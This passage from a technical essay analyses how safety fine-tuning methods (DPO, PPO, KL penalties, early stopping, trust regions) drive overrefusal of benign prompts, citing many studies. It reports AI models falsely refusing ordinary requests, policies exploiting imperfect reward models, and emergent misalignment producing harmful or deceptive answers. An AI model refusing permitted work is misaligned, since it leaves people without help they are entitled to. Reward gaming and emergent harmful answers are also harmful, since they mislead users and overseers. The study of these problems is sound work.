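| Suan | 7.4% | 4.0% | 11.6% |
| SafeDPO | 17.7% | 20.6% | 5.1% |
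| DPO | 25.3% | 31.7% | 4.8% |

IPO avoided most of the overrefusal but gained little safety. Suan had about the same rate of false refusals and let through less than half as many attacks. Llama 3.1 was an exception. On that model, IPO cut successful attacks to 9.9% and refused 2.5% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 8.2% and 3.6% for Suan. DPO was safer than Suan on average but refused about eight times as many OR-Bench prompts, so the choice between them depends on how much a false refusal matters.

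Suan also had an advantage in tuning, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings partly by its XSTest results on Llama 3.1, while the other methods used the defaults from their original papers. The differences they tuned on were small. XSTest refusals ranged from 7.0% to 9.1% as τ varied, and two of their tables give 7.0% and 6.2% for the same model at the same settings.

They then swept beta for DPO, SafeDPO and Suan on Llama 3.1 8B. In DPO and SafeDPO, changing beta didn't predictably limit how far the model drifted from the reference. At a beta of 0.01, DPO's output deteriorated so badly that its attack success rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety. But in an earlier study of DPO's reference policies, general helpfulness was highest at 0.01 or 0.02, so that value isn't always too low. With Suan, raising beta brought the model steadily closer to the reference.

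Here "closer" refers to benchmark scores. Cherednichenko and Klypa plot those scores against beta but don't give KL values, so their sweep can't show at what divergence false refusals rose. It does suggest that an engineer can't keep a DPO run within a budget by choosing beta in advance.

### When refusal training makes a model refuse less

DPO can make a model refuse less even when every pair in the data favours the safer response. Its loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two responses in each pair, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose a preferred refusal drops from 20% to 10% and the rejected answer drops from 10% to 1%. The loss falls because the refusal was twice as likely as the answer and is now ten times as likely. But other responses have gained 19 percentage points of probability, and some of them may be harmful.

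Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found it even with a single prompt and one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that gained probability included "No" and "Never".

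Razin and colleagues used DPO to train the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. By the bound on refusals, the model must have moved at least 0.37 nats on these prompts. It could have reached a 100% refusal rate by moving as little as 0.30 nats. A divergence of 0.4 nats could therefore mean either a much safer model or a much less safe one.

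Razin and colleagues' theory attributes the fall in refusals to pairs whose two responses have very similar representations inside the model. For these pairs, a training step that makes the rejected response less likely also makes the preferred one less likely. Two refusals in slightly different words would be an example. To find such pairs, the researchers add up the model's hidden embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network) over each response. They take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the fall in refusals, and it worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred response.

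Displacement doesn't always reduce refusals. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's experiments on Gemma 2, DPO and SafeDPO both made the preferred responses less likely, but the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 4.0% to 13.6% with DPO and to 18.4% with SafeDPO. Much of the displaced probability presumably went to other refusals. An engineer who sees the preferred responses losing probability during a DPO run can tell that the model is moving, but not whether it is becoming more or less likely to refuse.

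### Comparing methods at equal divergence

A new training method may produce fewer false refusals only because it changes the model less. To rule this out, researchers can adjust each method's penalty until all the models end up equally far from the reference. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, when they compared GRPO with FRPO, a variant meant to make safety training survive later fine-tuning. They tuned the penalty weight, beta, so that every safety-trained model finished about 0.1 nats per token from the same starting model.

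Two of their other results show why this matters. In one, they weakened FRPO's penalty so the model could move further during safety training, and it kept more of its safety after later fine-tuning. If they had compared FRPO at a weak penalty with GRPO at a strong one, they could have credited the method with a benefit that came from the extra divergence.

In the other, they fine-tuned the safety-trained models on Alpaca and measured how far each had moved from its safety-trained version. GRPO had the highest safety score while this distance was small, but it fell behind FRPO as the distance grew. A comparison at a single distance could therefore have favored either method, depending on the distance chosen. Full curves avoid this problem, and decoding-time realignment can produce them with little compute.

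The FRPO experiments also cast doubt on 6 nats as a general limit. At 0.1 nats per token, any response longer than 60 tokens exceeds 6 nats. The training data included 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, with a reward for helpful answers, and the average reward on these prompts rose slightly during training. Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude from this reward, rather than from a count of refusals, that the models avoided overrefusal. The 0.1 figure is an average over harmful and harmless prompts, so the divergence on the harmless ones may have been lower.

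There is some evidence that a divergence threshold can hold across models, but it concerns loss of general helpfulness, not false refusals. Sabbaghi and colleagues took safety-trained versions of Mistral and of Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. In all of them, general helpfulness nearly collapsed at a divergence of around 0.3 nats per token from the safety-trained model. They used the same training task throughout, so the threshold might differ with other data. No comparable experiment has tracked false refusals.

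To test whether divergence explains overrefusal, researchers should compare models with equal divergence on borderline prompts. If one model refuses 5% of these prompts at 0.5 nats and another refuses 20%, a cap of 0.5 nats does little to determine the refusal rate. To choose the better training method, researchers should instead compare models with equal harmful compliance. A method may be better because it barely moves the model on benign prompts, and matching divergence there would hide that advantage. The published results for Suan and DPO allow neither comparison, because the two let through different numbers of attacks and have no reported divergence.

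## Following checkpoints and choosing when to stop

Engineers can get much of what a penalty sweep provides from a single run by saving checkpoints as the model moves away from its reference policy and keeping the one that best balances safety and helpfulness. This can limit overrefusal if the model learns to refuse harmful requests before it starts refusing harmless ones. Experiments with reward models show that stopping early can preserve general response quality, but the few studies that tracked refusals through training had conflicting results on whether it would also limit overrefusal.

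### How quality rises and falls with divergence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against an imperfect reward model before quality falls. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

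The gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the reverse KL from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed one of two formulas:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ by method and proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how soon overoptimisation cancels the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

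Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The shape of each curve around its peak doesn't depend on a or b, so one table covers every case.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
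| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

In reinforcement learning, stopping at half the divergence at which reward peaks loses only 5% of the reward gain. If false refusals increase with divergence, engineers can stop well before the peak and lose little reward.

### Stopping early compared with a penalty

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of different strengths, the proxy reward at a given divergence rose, but the gold reward did not measurably improve and still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, so they compare its effect to early stopping. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

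The exact solution to the penalised objective helps to explain the similarity. It shifts the log-probability ratio between two responses by their difference in reward divided by beta. Under idealised learning dynamics without a penalty, the same ratio shifts at a constant rate proportional to that difference. With time in suitable units, stopping at time t therefore gives the optimal policy for a beta of 1/t.

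Under other dynamics the two can differ, which affects refusals. In the earlier mix of prompts, harmful ones start with a 50% refusal rate and a refusal bonus of four points, while benign ones start with a 2% rate and a bonus of one point. At a beta of 1, the optimal policy refuses harmful prompts 98% of the time and benign ones 5% of the time.

Now suppose the engineers use plain gradient ascent without a penalty, and the log-odds of refusal on each prompt can change independently. The log-odds then rise at a rate of D · p(1−p), where D is the bonus for refusing and p is the current refusal rate. Refusals grow slowly where they are rare, because there are few refusals to reinforce. When the model refuses harmful prompts 98% of the time, it refuses benign ones only about 3% of the time. Early stopping does slightly better than the penalty in this example. But a real network uses the same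 parameters for both kinds of prompt, so training on the harmful ones could erase the advantage.

If early stopping and a penalty give similar results, a single unpenalised run with frequent checkpoints can replace much of a sweep. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Checkpoints saved at equal step intervals are then increasingly far apart in KL, and about three quarters of the final divergence occurs in the second half of the run.

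A stopping point chosen for one training method shouldn't be reused for another. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same stage of optimisation. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL works well for following a single method but not for comparing methods. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting the reward, while small, well-targeted changes can alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. A new tendency to open with a refusal could easily be one of these targeted changes.

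### An early peak in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to overoptimise, but its results can still get worse with more training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops separating a pair of responses once the margin between them is wide enough. They tried seven values of beta for each method, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against the ones in the dataset.

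With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak penalty did best after about a quarter of a pass through the data, then declined while the divergence kept growing. The researchers tested only four intermediate checkpoints per run, so the true peaks could have come somewhat earlier or later.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

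The stopping point also depended on the model. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values under the same settings and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to overoptimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. A stopping rule tuned on a small model may not suit a larger one.

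The usual training metrics would not have been enough to identify the best checkpoint. With DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy in ranking the training pairs correlated much with the win rate. With IPO there was a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

DPO code often logs how far the average log-probability of the preferred responses has fallen from its value under the reference policy. If engineers first fine-tuned the reference policy on those responses, this fall approximates the forward KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates rose and fell with this estimate much as they did with reverse KL. The estimate is unreliable in safety training, where the preferred responses may be refusals that the reference policy would rarely have given.

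### The budget and the amount of preference data

The best stopping point for reward also depends on how much data went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive the following relation, where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats:

gain in true reward ∝ √( min( log M, K ) )

While K is smaller than log M, more divergence increases true reward. Beyond that point, the data can't support further gains, and the policy increasingly exploits the reward model's errors. Since log 10 is about 2.3, ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence. The full formula also includes the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, which measures how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others.

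The experiments testing the dependence on M used reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of responses from the reference policy. Neither method trains a policy, so the results leave out the wasted divergence that training adds.

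This kind of budget is far too loose to control refusals. On prompts that the reference policy refuses 2% of the time, an extra 2.3 nats would be enough to raise the refusal rate to about 73%.

All three studies measured reward or win rates, and none counted refusals. The peaks in those measures show where general quality starts to fall, which could be well after overrefusal begins. If a reward model scores refusals too highly, the reward could even keep rising because the model refuses more.

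### Refusals that rise early

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest record of overrefusal developing during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, on 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and tracked the probability that the model would give one of a list of refusal phrases. For the request "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", this probability was about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

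The 10% figure comes from a single ordinary prompt and may be too high, because the list of refusal phrases includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", and adding their probabilities counts some responses twice. But the average refusal probability also rose sharply on 300 general prompts, XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and a set of harmful prompts. Greedy decoding could have hidden much of this rise.

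The model's actual refusals also increased. As it improved at refusing harmful prompts, its compliance with XSTest's safe prompts dropped sharply. Stopping earlier would have meant fewer false refusals but also less safety. Lu and colleagues didn't report the KL divergence from the starting model, so we can't tell from their results whether false refusals began rising at a particular value.

They explain the spillover with a formula for how one training step on a prompt x changes the model's predictions on another prompt x′:

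Δ log π(y|x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's logits on the training prompt, which measures how strongly the example pushes the model to change. K, the similarity kernel, is the product of the gradients of the logits on the two prompts, and it is large when both sets of logits depend on the same parameters in similar ways. A converts the resulting change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. To keep the calculation manageable, Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token of the response.

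Using 25 prompts of each type, Lu and colleagues found that the kernel between harmful prompts and XSTest's safe prompts was large and fairly stable throughout training. An update that teaches the model to refuse a harmful prompt would therefore also affect its response to a similar-looking safe one. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* also traced overrefusal to overlapping gradients. However, Lu and colleagues report the kernel's overall size, which is never negative, so it measures how strongly two prompts are linked but not whether a given update makes refusal more or less likely.

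If the kernel is stable, the formula also suggests that spillover should be greatest while the model is still learning to refuse harmful prompts and should fade once it has learned. For the first token of a refusal, the push in G is one minus the token's current probability, so it falls from 0.98 when the probability is 2% to 0.02 when the probability is 98%. Once the model has learned to refuse harmful prompts, stopping would prevent little further overrefusal, but stopping any earlier would leave the model unsafe.

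To weaken the link, Lu and colleagues add a stage of contrastive training before the usual safety training. This stage moves the model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts apart. It uses XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 500 harmful ones, and it leaves the model's later layers unchanged. The table compares the results with and without the extra stage. OR-Bench is a fairer test than XSTest, because the model was trained on XSTest's prompts during the contrastive stage.

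| | OR-Bench prompts refused, without the stage | OR-Bench prompts refused, with it | Safe responses to harmful prompts, without | Safe responses to harmful prompts, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 17% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 29% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 15% | 93% | 91% |

On the two larger models, false refusals fell by more than half with almost no loss of safety, though the Llama model lost 2 to 6 percentage points on each of five tests of general knowledge and reasoning. After the contrastive stage, the smallest model's refusal probability rose only on harmful prompts. Preparing the model this way improved the trade-off between safety and overrefusal, whereas an earlier checkpoint from the standard run would have reduced overrefusal only by giving up safety.

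### Ten epochs without a rise in overrefusal

In March 2025, a team reported a different pattern with its dual-objective method of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse while making it unlearn harmful knowledge. A variant gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. The team tracked training for ten epochs, or passes through the data. Most of the gain in robustness to attacks came in the first epoch. Overrefusal didn't rise over the remaining nine, and the best trade-off usually came at the end of training.

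Stopping these runs early would not have reduced overrefusal and might have missed the best checkpoint. A study of closely matched harmful and benign prompts also found that longer training can reduce overrefusal. The kernel formula is consistent with this because it predicts that most of the spillover happens while the model is still learning to refuse, which it may have done within the first epoch. The sharp rise that Lu and colleagues saw would then have happened in the same early period.

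Another possible explanation is that benign examples cancelled out the spillover from the refusal training. The dual-objective runs included these examples to preserve the model's general abilities and repeated them in every epoch. Ten epochs on harmful prompts alone could have steadily increased false refusals. But benign data can't be the whole explanation, because about 95% of Lu and colleagues' training examples were benign too, and Alpaca did little to prevent overrefusal in Xue and colleagues' experiments. The type of benign data may matter more than the amount.

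The team's comparison of methods is a more direct problem for a divergence budget. DPO moved the model less than supervised training on refusals did, yet the DPO model refused more on XSTest. If engineers had set a budget between the two models' divergences, they would have accepted the DPO model and rejected the one that refused less. This fits Gao and colleagues' warning about using KL to compare different methods.

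The strength of this evidence depends on which XSTest prompts the refusal rate covers. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A perfect model would refuse none of the safe prompts but 44% of the full set. A model that refuses 180 unsafe prompts and 10 safe ones has a rate of 42% on the full set, as does one that refuses 150 unsafe and 40 safe. If the rate covers all 450 prompts, DPO's higher figure could partly reflect better safety, and a flat rate over ten epochs could result from a rise in false refusals and an equal fall in correct ones.

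The team also found that robustness to attacks correlated with how far the model's token probabilities shifted during training. A tight cap on divergence might therefore have made these models less safe, and it was not needed to stop overrefusal from rising.

### Early stopping for another side effect

Early stopping has also worked against emergent misalignment, a different side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with the same models trained on secure code. For each run that developed emergent misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the two versions showed no significant difference in alignment.

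In five of seven such runs, that checkpoint had already learned at least 90% of the task, and the average over all seven was 93%. But the stopping point varied between seeds. One run of Qwen3-235B was safe until step 24 of 40, by which time it had learned 97% of the task. Another run of the same model was safe only until step 12, when it had learned 75%.

The method failed when the training task was closer to the side effect. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained models to give reckless medical advice and tested them with questions about subjects such as harm and safety. Misalignment appeared after an average of 39% of the task, and no model could reach 90% without it. Overrefusal of borderline prompts is probably more like the medical case, because those prompts closely resemble the harmful ones in the training data. Stopping early might more easily prevent false refusals of ordinary requests.

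### A stopping rule

Since refusals can rise early and fall later, engineers shouldn't end a run the first time overrefusal exceeds a limit. A safer approach is to complete the planned run, save checkpoints along the way, and choose among them afterwards. Engineers should set the limits before training so that the results don't influence them. For example, they might require that the model

- helps with no more than 5% of harmful prompts
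- refuses no more than 10% of borderline prompts
- refuses no more than 1% of ordinary prompts.

Among the checkpoints that meet all three limits, they choose the one that refuses the fewest borderline prompts. If sampling error could explain the difference in refusals between two checkpoints, they choose the one that diverges less from the reference policy, since it is more likely to have kept that policy's other abilities.

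**The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the rule.** The divergence is the reverse KL per response, measured on the borderline prompts.

| Checkpoint | Divergence (nats) | Harmful prompts helped | Borderline prompts refused | Ordinary prompts refused | Meets all limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 60% | 2% | 0.2% | No |
| 1 | 0.03 | 31% | 4% | 0.2% | No |
| 2 | 0.12 | 14% | 9% | 0.4% | No |
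| 3 | 0.27 | 8% | 12% | 0.6% | No |
| 4 | 0.48 | 3% | 9% | 0.4% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.75 | 2% | 6% | 0.3% | Yes |
| 6 | 1.08 | 2% | 11% | 0.5% | No |

Checkpoints 4 and 5 meet the limits. Checkpoint 4 refuses 9% of the borderline prompts and checkpoint 5 refuses 6%. With 1,300 prompts, this difference is unlikely to be chance, so the engineers choose checkpoint 5. If they had only 250 prompts, it could easily be chance, and they would choose checkpoint 4.

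A divergence budget would have led to a worse choice here. Only checkpoint 1 is within 0.084 nats, the budget that would guarantee a refusal rate below 10%, and it still helps with 31% of harmful prompts. A budget of 0.3 nats would allow the first three checkpoints, none of which is acceptable. Stopping when borderline refusals first passed 10% would have ended the run at checkpoint 3, before the two acceptable checkpoints.

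Divergence is still useful for deciding when to test. If it jumps between two checkpoints, the engineers can save and test more checkpoints in that part of the next run. They should also retest the chosen checkpoint on new prompts, because the lowest of several noisy refusal rates is likely to be an underestimate. If no checkpoint meets the limits, the engineers need to change the training data or the method rather than the stopping point.

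## Penalties, controllers and trust regions that enforce a budget

Choosing among saved checkpoints doesn't limit how far the model moves during training. To keep a run within a divergence budget, engineers can set a fixed penalty, adjust the penalty along the way, treat the budget as a mathematical constraint, or stop training at the limit. Only stopping guarantees that the final model is within the budget, and only if divergence is measured accurately.

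### A fixed penalty

In theory, a fixed beta can have the same effect as a cap on divergence. Suppose the optimal policy for some beta has a divergence of δ. *Advanced Policies* (2020) shows that no other policy with a divergence of δ or less earns more reward. If one did, it would have more reward and no more divergence, so it would beat the optimal policy on the penalised objective, which is impossible. But it is hard to know which beta leads to which δ, since even runs that differ only in their random seed can end at different divergences.

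If the reward has a limited range, beta does imply a ceiling. Take a judge that scores every response between 0 and 1. Any policy that beats the reference on the penalised objective must gain at least β · KL in average reward. By Pinsker's inequality, the gain can't exceed √(KL/2). Together these give

KL ≤ 1 / (2β²)

A budget of 0.084 nats, which keeps a 2% refusal rate below 10%, would then need a beta of about 2.4, nearly 50 times the 0.05 used in open-instruct. A beta that large would also prevent most of the safety training. Even if refusing a harmful prompt earned one point more than answering it, the optimal policy would refuse 60% of the time, up from 50%.

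At a beta of 0.05, the ceiling is 20 nats, because the gain in reward can't exceed one point. A fixed penalty is simple and has no extra components that can fail, but engineers have to find the right value through trial runs.

### A controller

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted beta during training with a feedback controller. After each update, it compares the measured KL with a target:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

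new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. Clipping reduces the relative error from 0.5 to 0.2, so beta grows by only 2% per update, as it would if the KL were 60. At that rate, beta takes about 35 updates to double.

Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million responses in batches of 512 or 1,024, so if beta changed once per batch, the 35 updates needed to double it took only 1% to 2% of the training. A sudden jump in KL could still damage the model in that time.

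The controller also weakens the penalty at the start of a run. The KL begins at zero, far below the target, so beta shrinks by 2% per update until the KL reaches 4.8 nats. The next table shows the result if the KL rises by 0.05 nats per update.

| Updates | KL (nats) | Next change in beta | Beta, relative to its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2% | 100% |
| 96 | 4.8 | −2% | 14% |
| 120 | 6.0 | 0 | 11% |
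| 144 | 7.2 | +2% | 14% |
| 180 | 9.0 | +2% | 29% |

The penalty is weakest just as the KL reaches the target, and at 9 nats it is still less than a third of its original strength. Control engineers call this build-up *windup*. A real KL curve would respond to beta, so it might level off sooner, but the falling beta would also make it rise faster early on.

The controller can then overcorrect, because beta keeps growing until the KL falls back to 6, and the penalty may be far too strong by then. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) ran PPO with an adaptive controller and an initial beta of 0.05. The reward began to drop partway through, which the paper attributes to the penalty growing until it outweighed the reward. Without any KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher divergence.

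Engineers can avoid the early slump by keeping beta at or above its starting value. They can also use a PID controller, which responds to the error's current size, accumulated total and rate of change. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert traces this approach to work on constrained reinforcement learning from 2020. He says common practice has since returned to a small fixed beta, or to none.

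The best argument for a controller is that different seeds end at about the same KL, which makes runs comparable. But a target small enough to limit refusals is hard for a controller to maintain when the KL estimate comes from few responses. For small divergences, the variance of the log-probability ratio is about twice the KL, so at 0.084 nats an estimate from 64 responses has a standard error of about 0.05. With 1,024 responses, the standard error is 0.013, which could be small enough for a controller to use.

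### A constraint with a learned multiplier

Constrained optimisation starts from the budget B itself. The engineers maximise the reward subject to KL ≤ B, by training the policy on

E[ r ] − β · (KL − B)

and updating beta, now called a Lagrange multiplier, after each step:

new β = max( 0, β + η · (KL − B) )

Here η is the learning rate for the multiplier, beta. Beta rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. If training settles, either the divergence equals the budget or beta is zero because the budget wasn't restricting the policy. Unlike Ziegler and colleagues' controller, this rule changes beta in proportion to the excess. With a budget of 6 nats, a KL of 60 raises beta 18 times as much as a KL of 9.

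*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) used a learned multiplier to keep a robot arm's policy close to a reference policy representing human behaviour. The constraint applies in every state, so staying close in some states can't offset a large departure in another. The multiplier's learning rate was 0.000003, a hundredth of the policy's. A slow multiplier reduces oscillation because the policy can adjust before the penalty changes again, but it also leaves the policy over budget for longer.

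This method guarantees the right divergence only once training has converged, and language-model runs often end before then.

DPO needs a different approach, because its beta doesn't reliably control divergence. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) chooses a separate beta for each preference pair at each step. It uses the mixing formula behind decoding-time realignment to estimate what a slightly stronger or weaker penalty would have produced. This adds almost no computation, since DPO already computes the reference policy's outputs. But the method adjusts the penalty without a target divergence, so it doesn't enforce a budget.

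### A hard stop

*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combined a controller with a hard limit. It tried initial betas from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20, because in the authors' experience higher values were associated with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Engineers can salvage a run that exceeds the budget by returning to the last checkpoint within the budget, or by continuing to train on the KL penalty alone until the policy is back under the limit. They can also use decoding-time realignment to mix the final model with the reference policy in proportions that meet the budget, though this weakens wanted refusals as well as unwanted ones.

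A hard stop is the easiest method to check from outside, since anyone with both models can measure the distance between them, but it is also the most wasteful if the budget is wrong. I would pair it with one of the gentler methods, as in the style-control work, so that the run rarely reaches the limit.

### Small steps and total drift

Trust regions limit each update instead of the whole run. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) maximises the expected improvement subject to a strict limit on the KL from the previous policy. As *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, this guarantees that the policy improves as long as it stays inside the region, but it requires second-order optimisation, which is computationally expensive. PPO replaced the limit with clipping, which takes less compute.

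Schulman and colleagues also tested a version of PPO with an adaptive penalty. It doubles beta when an update's KL is more than 1.5 times the target and halves it when the KL is below the target divided by 1.5. It can change beta as much in one update as Ziegler and colleagues' controller can in 35. It did worse than clipping in their experiments. Its target applies to each update separately, so it doesn't set a budget for the whole run.

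For a small change Δ in the model's parameters, the divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter. The KL grows with the square of the change, so doubling a step quadruples its divergence. Suppose a run takes 20 steps of 0.001 nats each. If the steps go in unrelated directions, their divergences simply add up, to about 0.02 nats. If they all go in the same direction, the total change is 20 times as large as one step, and the divergence is 400 times as large, or 0.4 nats.

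Safety training may well be closer to the second case, because many updates push the model towards refusing. If a prompt started with a 2% refusal rate, 20 steps of 0.001 nats that all favoured refusing would raise the rate to about 30%. The total divergence would be about 0.6 nats, which is more than the approximation gives for a change that large.

Engineers could in principle guarantee that the total movement stays within budget by making each update small enough. For a budget of 0.084 nats over 2,000 updates, each update would have to stay below about 0.00000002 nats, and the model would hardly learn anything.

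Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's trust region, which implicitly limits each update, makes the KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. They also observed less overoptimisation with this limit than with an explicit KL penalty, but did not know why.

### Moving the reference

A budget measured from a moving reference has the same weakness. Trust-region DPO periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy, or moves the reference part of the way towards it. Each replacement makes the full budget available again.

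With a penalty, the effect is easy to calculate. Training to the optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If the result becomes the new reference and the engineers train again, the same factor applies a second time. After n rounds, the policy is

π_n(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( n · r(x, y) / β )

Replacing the reference n times therefore has the same effect as dividing beta by n. With a beta of 1 and a one-point bonus for refusing, the first round raises the refusal rate from 2% to 5%. After four rounds the rate is 53%, the same as after one round with a beta of 0.25, even though every round used a beta of 1.

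### The 2026 move away from reference penalties

Several prominent training recipes from 2026 have no penalty for diverging from a fixed reference. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight Chinese model, describes removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks "to accelerate RL improvement". The tasks covered mathematics, science, code and problems requiring tools, and a response earned a reward only if it succeeded.

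In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal and found that runs often collapsed after 300 steps. According to the June 2026 version of their paper, a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward overall. They don't say by how much. Their final recipe sets the penalty's coefficient, beta, to zero.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also uses no fixed reference policy. Its objective penalizes the squared log ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the samples. This penalty restrains each update and resets at the next one. It is related to a KL penalty, although Lambert describes the Kimi recipes as having no KL penalty at all.

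These recipes mainly limit drift from the *sampling policy*, the version of the model that generated the responses. The model being trained can differ from it because the training and text-generation programs compute slightly different probabilities, or because the responses come from an older version. GLM-5's recipe drops tokens for which the two programs' probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. Kimi K2.5's recipe discards the gradient for tokens whose log probability ratio falls outside a set interval.

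TMax uses Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which replaces PPO's clipping rule. PPO's rule is based on the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this is too strict with rare tokens and too lenient with common ones. A token that goes from 0.1% to 0.13% exceeds a 20% clipping limit, while one that goes from 80% to 95% does not. DPPO instead estimates how much the whole distribution has changed. TMax's version masks a token once its probability has moved by more than 10 percentage points.

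The newer TMax rule could be worse than PPO's at limiting overrefusal. If a refusal opening has a probability of 2%, PPO's objective stops rewarding an increase at 2.4%, but the TMax rule takes effect only at 12%. Going from 2% to 50% would take at least 18 updates under PPO's rule and 5 under TMax's. Learning rates are usually too low for either limit to matter much at each step, but the TMax rule offers less protection against a rare refusal becoming common. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPPO applies the same threshold at every position, whereas refusals often depend on the first few tokens.

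The move away from reference penalties isn't universal. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (September 2026), a paper on logical reasoning, combines clipping with a KL penalty to a fixed reference, even though its rewards come from formal verification. GLM-5's developers removed the pull towards an earlier policy from one training stage but added a similar pull in the final stage, which restores skills lost during training. In that stage, earlier checkpoints act as teachers, and the reward is higher for responses that the teacher gives a high probability relative to the model's own. This amounts to reducing the reverse KL from those checkpoints.

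### Whether safety training can do without the penalty

Lambert attributes the change to verifiable rewards being much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. A program that checks a mathematical answer is hard to exploit, so there is less need to keep the policy near its starting point. Safety training usually relies on a learned reward model or a language-model judge, and either may score refusals too highly.

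Without a reference penalty, if refusing a benign prompt earns even slightly more reward than answering it, the optimal policy always refuses that prompt. A trust region around the sampling policy affects only how many updates it takes to reach that policy.

The other motive for the new trust regions, instability, is also weaker for refusal training, much of which consists of a single prompt and a single response. Ivison and colleagues found that instability increased after 10 turns of interaction and didn't appear in pilot experiments with fewer than five.

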